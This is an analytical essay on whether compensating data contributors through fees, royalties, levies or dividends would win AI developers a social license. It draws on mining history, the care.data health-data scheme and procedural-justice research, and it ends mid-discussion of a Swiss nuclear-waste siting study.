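# Does Paying Data Contributors Win Public Acceptance for AI Development?

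## Who supplies the data for AI, and the case for paying them

Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) models on people's writing, art, recordings, personal data and paid labeling work. Anyone whose work or data is used this way is a data contributor. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), contributors include billions of internet users. Most never agreed to this use, and most have received nothing. Authors' groups, legislators and at least one developer, the French company Mistral, have called for some form of payment.

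These proposals rest on two claims, and a person can accept either without the other. The first is that developers owe contributors the money. The second is that paying would earn developers a social license, which is the continuing acceptance of an activity by the people it affects. A social license goes beyond what the law requires, and the people affected can withdraw it.

### How training uses data

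A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a very long list of numbers called parameters, whose values are set by training. A computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word the author wrote, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words. Image generators go through a similar process with pictures and captions. Developers call this stage pre-training, and the volume of data matters most here. A later stage, post-training, uses much smaller sets of chosen material, such as answers written by experts or comparisons in which a person marks the better of two replies. This curated material commands premium prices (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025, *The Economics of AI Training Data*).

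Training gives the developer a set of parameters rather than a collection of sources, and usually nobody can tell which of millions of sources a given answer came from. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) call tracing outputs to sources a largely unsolved problem. They note that published work also reaches users when chatbots look up web pages to answer a question, as many now do. In those cases the system can at least name the page.

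The value of one contribution is just as hard to determine. Models improve with more data, but by less and less, so removing one novel from the training set would make no noticeable difference, even though there would be no model without the text as a whole. A contributor's share can look like almost nothing or like part of a very large sum, depending on whether one prices the single work or all the text together, and much of the disagreement over how much to pay comes from this choice.

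### Four kinds of contributor

The best-known data contributors are authors and artists whose work developers copied. The law professors Pasquale and Sun (2024) give two standard examples in *Consent and Compensation*. Books3 is a dataset of nearly 200,000 copyrighted e-books that Meta, Bloomberg and others used for training. LAION is an open collection covering billions of captioned images. Its makers took the image addresses from a crawl of the web, apparently without asking the photographers. These contributors had a market for their work before AI, and many of them hold copyrights, which give them a legal basis to sue.

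Platform users are far more numerous and have a weaker claim to payment. Someone who posts on a forum has usually accepted terms of service that let the company reuse the posts. Reddit, a network of discussion forums moderated by volunteers, licenses its users' posts to Google for about $60 million a year, and the users get none of it. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025), based on interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, uses the term "reluctant data contributor" for people who have no real choice about their data ending up in AI systems.

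A smaller group knowingly sells recordings or scans to AI companies, such as a musician's tracks, a video maker's unused footage, or a scan of a face. The sums are small. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give prices of $1 to $4 a minute for video and €0.30 to €2 for a music track.

Paid annotators do the labeling, ranking and writing that post-training needs, often through intermediaries such as Scale AI and Mercor. They mostly complain that the pay is low and hard to find out about. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) cites research and press reports that pay in the global south often falls below the minimum wage, and Pasquale and Sun mention content moderators who said they earned less than $1 an hour. But one of the projects in *Can Data Work be Reparative?* paid 1,200 Indian rupees an hour to contributors who included journalists, social workers and psychologists.

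AI companies spend a lot on data, but the money tends not to reach the people who created it. Of 24 major data deals from 2020 to 2025, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that only 7 compensated the original creator. They write that the other 17 reward only intermediaries, which is too strong, since their own table marks several of those as unclear, partial or not applicable. OpenAI agreed to pay the newspaper group News Corp more than $250 million over five years, with no share for its journalists. Journalists at *Le Monde* do get a quarter of that paper's AI revenue, because their union had the leverage to insist on it. The book publisher HarperCollins licensed titles to Microsoft at $5,000 each and split the fee equally with the author.

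Most creators without a large company behind them have no licensing deal to share in. Serena Dederding of the Copyright Licensing Agency, which licenses copying on behalf of authors and publishers, told a UK Parliament committee that deals tend to be between larger developers and larger publishers and news organizations, and that many creators cannot yet enter the market.

### Forms of payment

Proposals for compensation come in five main forms.

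- A flat fee is one agreed sum for the use of a work or a collection, however much the model earns later. HarperCollins' $5,000 per title is a flat fee.
- A royalty per use is a payment that recurs and grows with use of the material or with the revenue from it. The stock-photo company Shutterstock runs a fund that shares revenue in proportion to the volume each person contributed, as *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) describes.
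- Damages are money that a developer pays for having taken data unlawfully, by court order or in a settlement such as the $1.5 billion one between Anthropic and book authors.
- A levy is a charge that the law puts on a whole class of companies, for some collective body to divide among rights holders. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026) proposes one for the UK, on major training runs and heavy use of models, with an independent trust to distribute the proceeds.
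- A dividend to everyone is an equal payment to each member of the public, whether or not anyone can show that their data went into a model.

Schneier on Security's *The AI Dividend* proposed that large technology firms pay a fee on the output of models built from public data, and that every American receive a share. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports that the fund would hold an estimated $7 trillion or so and pay a first annual dividend of 5%, or roughly $1,000 a person.

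Data owners who are offered a fee or a royalty can in principle refuse to sell. Damages are paid after the data has been used. People receive money from a levy or a dividend whether or not they agreed to the use of their data.

### The case for paying

Pasquale and Sun contrast AI with search engines, which copied the web in order to send readers to it. A chatbot or image generator trained on the same pages supplies a substitute for them and seldom names its sources, so its developer gains from authors' work and may also take their customers. Pasquale and Sun's main moral ground for payment is unjust enrichment, the legal principle that nobody should keep a benefit that came to them unfairly at someone else's expense. Publishers Weekly's *Unethical AI Training Harms Creators and Society, Argues AI Pioneer* reports that Ed Newton-Rex, who founded the AI music company Jukedeck, said companies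 spend up to $1 million on an engineer and $1 billion on a model, yet many expect the data for free.

Pasquale and Sun suggest that legislators might go further and treat training data, taken together, as worth at least as much as the engineers or the computers. That doesn't follow from data being indispensable, because an indispensable input can still be cheap. Their suggestion is better read as a starting point for negotiation than as a valuation.

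Advocates of payment also argue that it would protect the supply of training data. If creators go unpaid while AI undercuts them, they say, fewer people will write and draw for a living, and later models will have to train on the output of earlier ones, which can make the later models worse ("model collapse"). This forecast may be wrong, but the unjust-enrichment argument doesn't depend on it.

Their remedy combines an opt-out, meant to provide consent, with a levy. A copyright owner who finds an output that copies or closely resembles a work can send the developer a notice, and the developer must then act, for instance by deleting the work from its datasets, filtering outputs, or removing the work's influence from the model. Without a documented copy, the owner cannot object to training, even if the work shaped the model. One study they cite found that the image generator Stable Diffusion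 copied from its training data only about 1.88% of the time. The opt-out therefore gives owners less control than the word "consent" in the title suggests, and the remedy relies mostly on the levy.

The levy would go to owners who have neither opted out nor signed a license. The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson objected that individual payments would be too modest to support anyone. In response, Pasquale and Sun calculate that a one-time levy of $5 million on OpenAI, divided evenly among the books in Books3, would provide at least $25 a book. A levy of $50 million on Microsoft, less than a thousandth of its 2023 net income, would provide $250. The charge could also fall on every large developer each year as a percentage of revenue. At 5%, a company with $10 billion in revenue would owe $500 million annually. Even if the shares were trivial, they argue, the levy would still deprive the firm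 of part of what it gained by wrongdoing.

They argue that opt-outs would not leave AI developers short of data, because few people use opt-out rights where they have them, and because researchers have matched the quality of Stable Diffusion 2 with only 3% of the LAION images. The second reason is in tension with the rest of their case, since if 3% is enough, most of the photographers in LAION supplied little that the developer needed.

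A more recent version gives up individual consent to reach more people. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), from the European policy organization Open Future, argues that even a well-functioning licensing market cannot reach most of the material that models train on. It proposes that any company selling access to such models in the EU pay a percentage of its EU revenue from those sales into a single fund. The larger part would go to creators and rights holders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers, and a fixed part would go to libraries, archives, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. In return, owners would lose their current right under EU law to keep openly available work out of training. The scheme would not cover work behind a paywall, which owners could still license or withhold.

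An economic study for the European Parliament (2025) also favored a compulsory license with an official royalty rate, ranking it above both voluntary licensing and free use under most of its assumptions. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* instead proposes a new exclusive right over AI training that would let owners bargain for a share.

The fixed share for libraries and open projects responds to a complaint that applies to any levy for copyright owners. Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons* argues that models have drawn on the whole open web, including what people shared without expecting to earn from it, and that a levy that pays only professional rights holders leaves those people out.

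### The payment argument

All of this concerns what developers owe. Pasquale and Sun explicitly rest their proposal on principle and decline to stake it on predicted results. But claims about results are never far away. Wührl and colleagues open by calling the present arrangement "socially unsustainable", and it is a short step from there to the hope that payment would make it sustainable. Spelled out, the payment argument runs:

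1. Much resistance to AI comes from how developers took the data.
2. Contributors would regard payment as putting this right.
3. The wider public, seeing contributors paid, would judge AI development fairer.
4. People who judge it fairer accept it, and go on accepting it.

Therefore payment wins AI a social license.

Premise 1 is a claim about causes, so it needs more support than the fact that people object. Edward Phelan's UK petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which gathered more than 10,000 signatures in 2026, fits it well. It asks for consent, licensing and fair pay, and adds that "this isn't about rejecting technology". In other cases the cause is less clear. Ajmani and colleagues present the closing of more than 8,000 Reddit forums as a protest against Reddit's dealings with AI firms, but the moderators were at least as angry about new fees that would shut down their favorite apps.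 Some resistance has no visible link to training data. The British MP Liam Byrne describes in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026) how American opposition to data centers spread across both parties over the summer, but people who object to a data center near their home may never have heard of training datasets such as Books3.

Premise 2 depends on what contributors think went wrong. Payment can repair the wrong if they object to not being paid, but if they object to having had no say, a payment they cannot refuse may seem to repeat it. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents creators and companies across film, music and publishing, took that view in a letter to Australia's prime minister, objecting that statutory licensing would give creators a tiny fraction of the value of stolen work. Its members include large businesses that profit from private deals, so the letter is weak evidence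 of what ordinary illustrators think. Some contributors may not feel wronged. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), creative workers tended to be less attached to work they had done for an employer, and were content with the pay they had received for it.

Paying creators for their data can also lead to AI taking their customers. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a platform that sells the work of two creators alongside AI content trained on it. If the platform pays nothing for data, it has to keep the price of human work low enough for the weaker creator to make the sales she needs to stay, because it loses her data if she leaves. If she gets a share of the AI revenue, she stays without those sales, and the platform raises the price of human work until the AI takes all of them. Both creators earn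 more, but whether the weaker one would be satisfied depends on whether she wanted the income or the customers. The assumption that creators can take their data with them fits a stock-photo site much better than the scraped web.

Premise 3 concerns people who receive nothing. They would have to notice the payments, care about them, and let them affect their view of AI as a whole. Politicians tend to assume something like this. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the UK parliamentary committee for culture and media, asked ministers in the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026) for rules that would give audiences, as well as creators, confidence in AI. *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) offers a hint of support, since its participants tied their willingness to use AI features to permission and pay for the people behind the data.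 But novice artists are much closer to being contributors than most members of the public are.

Premise 4 combines two claims, that judging something fair leads people to accept it and that their acceptance lasts. Acceptance here means not opposing AI development, which is weaker than approving of it. It would still have to last through the next model, the next round of data collection, and harms unrelated to data.

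Payment may change contributors' views of AI without changing the public's, or the reverse. An illustrator who starts to receive royalties may drop her objection to AI, while her neighbor, who gets no royalty and fears for his job, keeps his. A well-publicized settlement might instead satisfy newspaper readers and leave the writers angry. A dividend paid to everyone makes the two groups harder to distinguish. The AI Pledge for Humanity, a campaign for a universal income, argues that AI was trained on everybody's labor and that everybody is due a share. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) call for a tax that would secure the public's standing as co-owner of AI. If a payment like that won acceptance, it might be because people had received money, whether or not they cared how developers treat novelists.

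## What a social license is

According to the payment argument, paying data contributors would give AI developers a social license. Executives in mining, forestry and chemicals spread that phrase in the 1990s, after finding that a company with all its permits could still be unable to operate because local people had turned against it.

### Where the phrase came from

Most accounts credit Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, with coining the phrase "social license to operate". In 1996 a dam holding back mining waste failed at one of the company's mines in the Philippines, and toxic mud poured into a river and buried a village. An American opinion poll that year ranked mining last of 24 industries, below tobacco. Cooney told World Bank officials in March 1997 that the industry's problem was obtaining a social license to operate. Some writers instead credit Henson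 Moore, who led the American forest and paper industry's association and used the phrase in a trade magazine in October 1996.

*Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'* (Vanclay, 2026) shows, from old newspapers, speeches and theses, that neither man invented the phrase. John Colligan, a Shell director, used it in a speech in June 1996, the head of the National Australia Bank used it that August, and it appears in a 1996 doctoral thesis about colleges. All three used it without explanation, as if their audience already knew it. Vanclay traces the idea to an inquiry into the future of British companies that the Royal Society of Arts ran from 1993 to 1995, whose final report uses "licence to operate" 14 times in the same sense. The inquiry's director recalled hearing the idea in 1992 from Bob Malpas, a former managing director of BP, who told him it was often used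 in the extractive industries. This is one man's memory of a conversation three decades earlier, but if it is right, the usual story is wrong about the person and roughly right about the industry.

Early users of the phrase "social license" were nearly all executives discussing risks to their own companies, and they were vague about what it meant. When a new chief executive at the Canadian forestry company MacMillan Bloedel asked for a better "social licence" in 1997, his managers looked for a definition, found none, and settled on "meeting social expectations beyond the law".

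### Levels of acceptance

In 2011, two mining industry consultants, Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, turned the phrase "social license" into a model with four levels of community support for a project.

At the lowest level, people have withheld the license or withdrawn it. The next level is acceptance, which a company reaches through legitimacy, meaning that it follows the community's rules, including unwritten ones about whom to ask first. Above that is approval, which a company earns through credibility, by negotiating an agreement about who will do what and then keeping it. At the top is what Thomson and Boutilier call psychological identification, where residents regard the project as partly their own. That takes trust, meaning a willingness to risk loss through someone else's actions. The textbook *Business and Society* summarizes their view that trust grows out of shared experience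 and making oneself vulnerable to the other side, which takes years and can't be done by letter.

This model has no separate level for payment. A company can gain credibility by delivering a payment it promised, but the same payment may break the rules that acceptance depends on if it arrives before anyone has asked the residents what they want. The payment argument requires only the second level, acceptance. But premise 4 requires that acceptance to last, and people who merely tolerate a project have little reason to support it when something goes wrong.

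### What a social license is not

An identifiable authority issues a legal license and a court can enforce it, whereas nobody signs a social license. *The social licence for data-intensive health research* (Muller, Kalkman and colleagues, 2021) notes that a legal license may be something one can buy, and that some writers therefore call a social license a privilege or an informal agreement.

Legitimacy, the belief that an actor has the right to do something, is harder to separate from a social license. People may accept an activity because of that belief or for other reasons. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) describes three kinds of legitimacy: pragmatic, when people support an organization because it serves their interests; moral, when they think it does right; and cognitive, when they understand it and take it for granted.

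Contributors who receive royalties have a pragmatic reason to support AI developers. The wider public doesn't, so premise 3 depends on moral legitimacy, which means people would have to conclude that developers now behave rightly. AI might also gain cognitive legitimacy without any payment, because people stop noticing it.

Usefulness is not enough for a social license either. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes legitimacy from "alignment", which roughly means that a system does what people want, and uses social media as an example. Platforms became better aligned but still faced a political and social backlash over their legitimacy.

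People can also trust a company without granting it a social license, or grant the license without trusting the company. Someone may trust a company to run a safe mine and still not want a mine. Someone else may distrust the company but accept the mine because a government inspector visits every month.

Resignation is the hardest case to identify because from outside it looks the same as acceptance. An illustrator who believes that developers will take her drawings whatever she does has no reason to protest, and a survey might record her as not opposed. But a social license is acceptance that people can withdraw, and she never accepted the practice. The "reluctant data contributors" whom Ajmani and colleagues describe are in her position. One way to tell the two apart is that resigned people would start to object once it seemed worthwhile, for instance after someone else won a lawsuit, while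 most people who had accepted the practice would not.

### care.data

The English health-data scheme care.data failed despite having legal authority. It would have copied patients' records from general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) into a national database every month, for research and planning health services. A 2012 act of Parliament gave a new public body the power to collect identifiable records, and GPs' contracts required them to hand the records over unless a patient opted out.

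The National Health Service (NHS) announced the scheme in leaflets to 26.5 million households, according to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*. The leaflets were not addressed to patients by name, and Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015) point out in *The social licence for research* that they could pass for junk mail. They contained no opt-out form and explained the benefits but not the risks, although the body collecting the data acknowledged a small risk that someone could re-identify patients with rare diseases. Within weeks the objections were so strong that NHS England suspended the scheme in February 2014. Kelsey (2014), its national director for patients and information, conceded in *NHS England acts in response to concerns about information sharing* that patients needed more time to learn about the scheme and their right to object. Almost a year later,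 NHS England had still collected no patient data from GPs, according to its *Important information on data sharing opt out* (2015). In July 2016 a government statement, the NHS's *Review of health and care data security and consent*, announced that the scheme would close.

Carter and colleagues give three reasons. First, the scheme lacked what they call warrants of trust, the signs people use to judge whether someone responsible is in charge. They argue, for example, that few participants in medical research study the consent form, but that its existence reassures them. Second, the scheme changed the GP's role from keeping patients' confidences to passing them on under contract. Third, people could not be sure that the scheme served the public good, because one of its six official aims was economic growth and nobody had made clear which companies would see the data.

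In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences argued that the public would support much freer use of medical records than regulators allowed. Carter and colleagues doubt that this support carries over to schemes like care.data. Most of the evidence for it came from patients who had agreed to take part in a particular study, often of a disease they had themselves, whereas care.data was much more open-ended. The review that preceded care.data's closure found that the public broadly trusted the NHS with confidential data. So people can trust an institution, approve of research in general, and still refuse a specific scheme. A similar gap is likely between support for "paying creators" in polls and support for an actual payment scheme.

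Carter and colleagues based their explanation on documents and earlier research, and did not interview people who had opted out. If the only sign that a scheme lacks a social license is that it fails, the concept explains nothing. Their account partly avoids this problem because the defects they list were visible in the leaflet before the protests began. But bad management and opposition from GPs, who held the records, would each explain much of what happened.

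Lack of payment is not among the complaints that Carter and colleagues discuss. Their conditions for a social license are reciprocity, non-exploitation and service of the public good, and reciprocity, for them, begins with two-way communication rather than money. Paying each patient would not have restored the confidentiality of the consulting room, and it might have confirmed the suspicion that somebody was selling the records.

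### Objections to the concept

Critics have asked who issues this license. Muller and colleagues collected nine definitions from the biomedical literature. All nine identified who receives the license, but only three identified who grants it. If nobody in particular grants it, companies and activists can always find people who support their side. According to *The Social Licence to Operate* (2023), some in industry complain that the idea gives activists arbitrary power over companies that obey the law.

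Boutilier, in *How inter-sectoral power relations condition the meaning of the social licence*, replies that writers on the subject talk past one another because they picture different parties, with different amounts of power, on each side. He proposes sorting cases by those power relations, and accepts that in some of them a company needs no social license. This is useful when the parties are a mine and the villages around it, but less useful when nearly everyone is affected. Vanclay suggests treating the license as a metaphor that nobody should try to measure, but then nobody could find out whether a payment had won one. Testing the payment argument requires measuring at least acceptance, through surveys, votes or protest, and admitting that this captures only part of the idea.

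A more hostile criticism is that companies use the concept to manage their opponents. Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, describe it as the industry's response to opposition and a way to keep its projects viable. Murrey, Jackson and Volonterio (2023), in *Social Licence to Operate*, go further and argue that the concept replaces consent with acceptance, so that communities end up discussing how a mine will operate when they might have wanted to discuss whether there should be one. They contrast it with free, prior and informed consent, a community's right to agree to or refuse a project before it starts, though they think companies have bent that idea to their purposes too. They also quote Cooney's own explanation, that local communities had begun to attract influential allies abroad and so threatened companies with financial and reputational damage. Their close reading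 of nine influential works and of the writers' ties to industry is good evidence about where the concept came from, but much weaker evidence about what happened in any particular community.

Vanclay answers that the concept can still strengthen communities and push companies to listen. One of his own examples gives this mixed support. In December 1996 Jerry Ellis, deputy chairman of the Australian mining company BHP, admitted that it had not listened carefully enough to people along the river that its Ok Tedi mine in Papua New Guinea had filled with sediment. He said that a company needs a "social licence". By then the landholders had reached a settlement with BHP after long litigation. BHP had also just obtained a license to mine diamonds in Canada, after a public review at which people from the Ok Tedi region spoke against it. The phrase gave Ellis a way to describe the failure, but the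 lawsuit produced the settlement, and losing acceptance in Papua New Guinea did not stop BHP from getting a license in Canada.

Companies also tend to mistake silence for agreement. As Vanclay points out, the absence of protest does not show that a project has a social license. Evidence of acceptance is therefore weak unless people had a chance to refuse. Vanclay also says that obvious protest shows that a project has no license, but this seems too strong, since almost any large project will upset somebody, and Carter and colleagues say that a license does not require unanimity.

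### Who could license AI

The closest equivalent in AI to a mine with neighbors is a data center, and the companies behind data centers already treat nearby towns much as mining companies do. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей*, a Ukrainian article on the American backlash against AI, reports that they have been offering towns job guarantees, investment in clean water and, in one Louisiana parish, $50,000 bonuses for teachers. A town can often refuse a building permit, but data contributors have no comparable power, because they live everywhere and developers copied most of their work before they knew of it.

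Several writers have extended the idea to AI or to data. *Why AI Needs a Social License* (Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills, 2022), written for the Boston Consulting Group, defines a social license for AI as a common perception that a company has the right to use the technology for specific purposes. The license rests on responsibility (fair and explainable systems), benefit (advantages that at least match the costs) and a social contract (trust that companies will handle AI and data accountably). The article tells companies to talk to employees, software developers, consumers and shareholders, "among others", but doesn't name the people whose data trained the system. Yet one of its examples is about those people's data. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, built a database of more than three billion images from the internet. According to the article, when Clearview offered its system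 for tracing COVID-19 contacts, anger at how it had gathered the data prevented its use. The case fits premise 1 of the payment argument, though many people would object to facial recognition however a company obtained the photographs.

Verhulst and Addo, in *Beyond checking a box*, apply the idea to data reuse as a replacement for the consent box that people tick on a website. They argue that individual consent ignores the interests of groups and can block uses that would help everyone, such as tracking an epidemic. A social license would instead record what a community collectively accepts, after deliberation in "data assemblies" that include people whom such processes usually leave out. Including these people is hard. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), a Swiss study of people's willingness to donate data to AI for civic purposes, warns that a complicated interface will attract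 mostly well-educated donors, and the model will then learn only their perspectives. An assembly that relied on volunteers would have the same problem.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes how such an assembly might decide whether companies may train image generators on photographs from social media. The assembly includes people who don't use the platforms, because their friends post pictures of them. In the paper's example, the assembly refuses, mainly because users who uploaded pictures years ago could not have known that image generators would exist. A new assembly could decide differently about pictures that people uploaded after they knew. A license granted this way would have an issuer, a date and a limited subject, which answers the complaint that nobody grants a social license. But an assembly's decision is binding only if a law or a company makes it so, and the millions of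 people who didn't take part may not feel that it represents them.

The acceptance of at least four groups might count toward a social license. Contributors can sue or withhold new work. Users can stop using a product, though many people go on using things they disapprove of, so heavy use is weak evidence of a license. Workers can resist AI in their workplace, usually because they worry about their jobs rather than anyone's copyright. Voters can elect people who will restrict the industry. Payment for data would go to contributors, but the most damaging refusals may come from the other three groups. *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026) describes a collapse of trust in AI and lists its causes as safety scares, political blows, financial turmoil and leadership scandals, none of which is, on its face, a complaint about training data.

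### Can anyone buy one?

People who doubt the payment argument often say that developers want to "buy" a social license. This could mean that a company pays people to go along with something, or that it pays them what it owes, after which they may think better of it. Premises 2 and 3 describe paying what is owed, but a company that sets out to do that can easily end up paying people to go along.

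Suppose a company opens a quarry beside a town and pays every adult $2,000 a year on condition that they never object in public. Everyone signs, nobody protests, and the company announces that it has the town's acceptance. Some residents think the money is a fair trade for the dust, while others think the quarry is an outrage but need the money. The company doesn't have a social license, because outsiders can't tell who accepts the quarry when the contract keeps everyone quiet, and residents can't withdraw their acceptance without the freedom to object.

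The problem with the first arrangement was the condition of silence. The company could instead pay the same $2,000 to everyone, including the woman who pickets the gate each morning. If most of her fellow picketers then went home, that would be some evidence of acceptance, because they could have taken the money and kept picketing. The money may well have changed their minds, but that alone wouldn't make their acceptance a sham. People put up with airports and night shifts for what they get in return, and Suchman counts self-interest among the grounds of legitimacy.

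*The Normativity of Social Licence* argues that a community's actual approval is one consideration among several and cannot settle whether a practice deserves approval. This is true even when nobody is forced to approve. A poor town may freely accept a quarry that a rich one would have refused, and that difference may be a reason to worry about the offer.

Few proposals for paying data contributors would directly buy their silence, but some come closer than others. A legal settlement usually requires people to give up their claims over the conduct in question, though they can still complain about it. If a platform shares revenue only with current members, those who leave in protest lose that income. A levy imposes neither condition. Creators would receive their share whatever they said about AI, so a decline in their objections would be some evidence of acceptance. Yet under a levy with no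 opt-out, they still could not refuse the use of their work.

The quarry's dust also blows onto a second town, which gets no money and has signed no agreement. Even if every resident of the first town freely accepted the dust, that would not mean the second town accepts it, and the company would have to find some other reason for people there to put up with it. When only data contributors are paid, the wider public is in the second town's position.

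## How fair treatment leads people to accept decisions

Residents of the second town might still put up with the dust if they thought the company chose the quarry's site fairly. People more readily accept a decision that goes against them when they think it was made fairly, which psychologists call the fair-process effect. If the effect extends to AI, how developers decide about data and payment could matter to contributors who find the fee too small, and perhaps also to members of the public who get nothing.

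New Jersey officials encountered the effect by accident in the 1980s. To relieve the courts, they sent car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to a short arbitration hearing, whose result either side could reject. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reports that cases then took longer to finish. The share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, because people who would otherwise have settled went to a hearing. In surveys, they rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving money.

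### Control over the process

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this line of research in the 1970s. Their 1975 book distinguishes decision control, which is power over the result of a dispute, from process control, which is power over what evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. People who bargain keep both, while people who go to trial give up decision control but still present their own case.

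Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine disputes and several ways of resolving them, described without words such as "judge" and "lawyer". A strong majority thought the fairest way was for an advocate to argue each side's case before a neutral third party, who then decided. Later researchers found the same preference in European countries where judges investigate cases. People seemed willing to let someone else decide if they could first make their case.

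In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed a longer list of what makes a procedure fair. The psychologist Tom Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, sets out the six criteria:

- consistency, meaning similar treatment across people and over time
- suppression of bias
- accuracy
- correctability, meaning a chance to reverse a wrong decision
- representation of the people affected
- ethicality, meaning agreement with ordinary standards of decent conduct

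The usual way of collecting training data does badly on at least two of these. Developers did not consult contributors, and they cannot easily remove a novel from a finished model.

### Tyler's Chicago study

In spring 1984 Tyler's interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents. His main analysis covers the 652 who had more than superficial contact with the police or the courts in the past year, usually because they had called the police or an officer had stopped them. He asked them how favorable the result was, how fair the result and the procedure were, how satisfied they were, and what they now thought of the authorities.

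People's judgments of fairness explained, on average, 24% of the variation in their satisfaction and opinions beyond what the favorability of the result and treatment explained. Favorability explained only about 1% beyond what fairness explained. Tyler then compared the fairness of the result with the fairness of the procedure, using standardized coefficients, which show how strongly one measure goes with another when the rest are held constant (0 means not at all). The fairness of the result counted more for satisfaction with the result (0.44 against 0.33), while the fairness of the procedure counted more for opinions of the police and courts (0.43 against 0.23 on average). If data contributors react in the same way, a fair price would mainly affect how they feel about the price, while a fair procedure would mainly affect how they feel about the developer, which matters more for a social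 license.

People judged a procedure's fairness mostly by how hard the authorities seemed to try to be fair, followed by their honesty and by their politeness and concern for people's rights. Having a say mattered less than these, and as much as the quality of the decision. Consistency, which earlier studies had ranked first, made no significant difference.

A year later Tyler's team interviewed 804 of the same people again. In his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyler uses both rounds to argue that fair procedures make authorities seem legitimate, and that people who see authorities as legitimate are more likely to obey the law. People's opinions in the first round predicted their obedience in the second better than their earlier obedience predicted their later opinions, which is some evidence that the opinions came first. But Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, warns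 that several causal models can fit the same data. She considers the two-round analysis both the book's great strength and the part most in need of replication, since only 291 people in the second round had dealt with the authorities between the interviews.

Asking people whether they were treated fairly and then whether they were satisfied with their treatment is close to asking the same thing twice, so what people do is better evidence. MacCoun cites a study of arbitration in nine US states, in which litigants' decisions to accept an award were more closely related to how fair they thought the hearing was (0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20). Another study, of 996 workers who had been fired or laid off, found that their treatment during the dismissal was the best predictor of whether they filed a claim, ahead of the money they could expect from it.

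Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support the idea that fair procedure has its own effect, but this effect is hard to separate from that of a fair outcome. One from 2001 found a correlation of 0.64 between judgments of procedural and distributive justice, so people who think a process is fair usually think its result is fair too. Other meta-analyses found that each kind of judgment still has its own effects. A review of 45 studies by the management researchers Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld found that fair procedure usually matters most when the outcome is bad. This suggests that contributors who receive a token fee will care more about how the developer set it than contributors who receive a large one.

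### Why having a say matters

Thibaut and Walker thought people value having a say because it improves their chances of getting the outcome they want, as when a litigant is more likely to win because she can present her evidence. In 1988 the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed that people also value having a say as a sign of their standing in the group. Someone who listens politely and gives reasons is treating the speaker as a full member, and people want that even when it gains them nothing else.

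Under the first account, having a say should be worthless if it cannot change the decision, but under the second it should still be worth something. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 by giving students a work task and having the experimenter set the workload. One group had no say. The experimenter told a second group a tentative workload, heard their opinions, and then set a final one closer to what they wanted. He told a third group that his decision was final, but still invited their comments, listened, and calmly repeated the decision.

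The second group thought the procedure fairest, but the third group also thought it fairer than the students who had no say did. This supports Lind and Tyler, but the third group also felt they had more control, although they had none, so some of them may have liked commenting because they wrongly thought it helped. The second group's higher opinion of the procedure suggests that real influence matters too.

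If fair treatment matters because it shows respect from one's own group, it should matter less when the decision-maker is an outsider. MacCoun reports a study of union members in which fair treatment made most of them more willing to accept their supervisors' decisions, but not those who identified strongly with their ethnic minority and weakly with American society. Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008), in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, likewise argue from two experiments that expecting bias plays a key role in how people react to an outside group's authorities. Many illustrators probably see an AI company as a biased outsider, so courteous consultation may win less acceptance for the company than it does for a judge.

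Lind and the psychologist Kees van den Bos later argued that people use whatever information they have to decide whether to trust an authority, so they rely on the process when they cannot judge the result. In laboratory experiments, having a say mattered less to people who knew what others had received. This account supports applying the theory to AI, because a novelist has almost no way of telling whether $2,500 is a fair share for training on her book. On this account, she will give more weight to how the company arrived at the figure.

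### Process against outcome

Research on where to bury nuclear waste compares process and outcome more directly. In *The Process Matters*, Krütli, Stauffacher and colleagues (2012) ran three studies with Swiss volunteers: 53 people from universities, 56 from outside them, and 83 trainee teachers. Each volunteer ranked 11 descriptions of how the country might choose a site. The procedure ranged from selective information and decisions by experts to full information, active participation and money for independent advice. The descriptions also varied in the rule for choosing among safe sites and in the national policy outcome, meaning whether the country would build a repository at all and whether it would replace its old nuclear plants. Krütli and colleagues used the rankings to calculate how much weight the volunteers gave each feature.

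| Feature | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 30% | 34% | 45% |
| Rule for choosing the site | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| Outcome | 47% | 48% | 28% |

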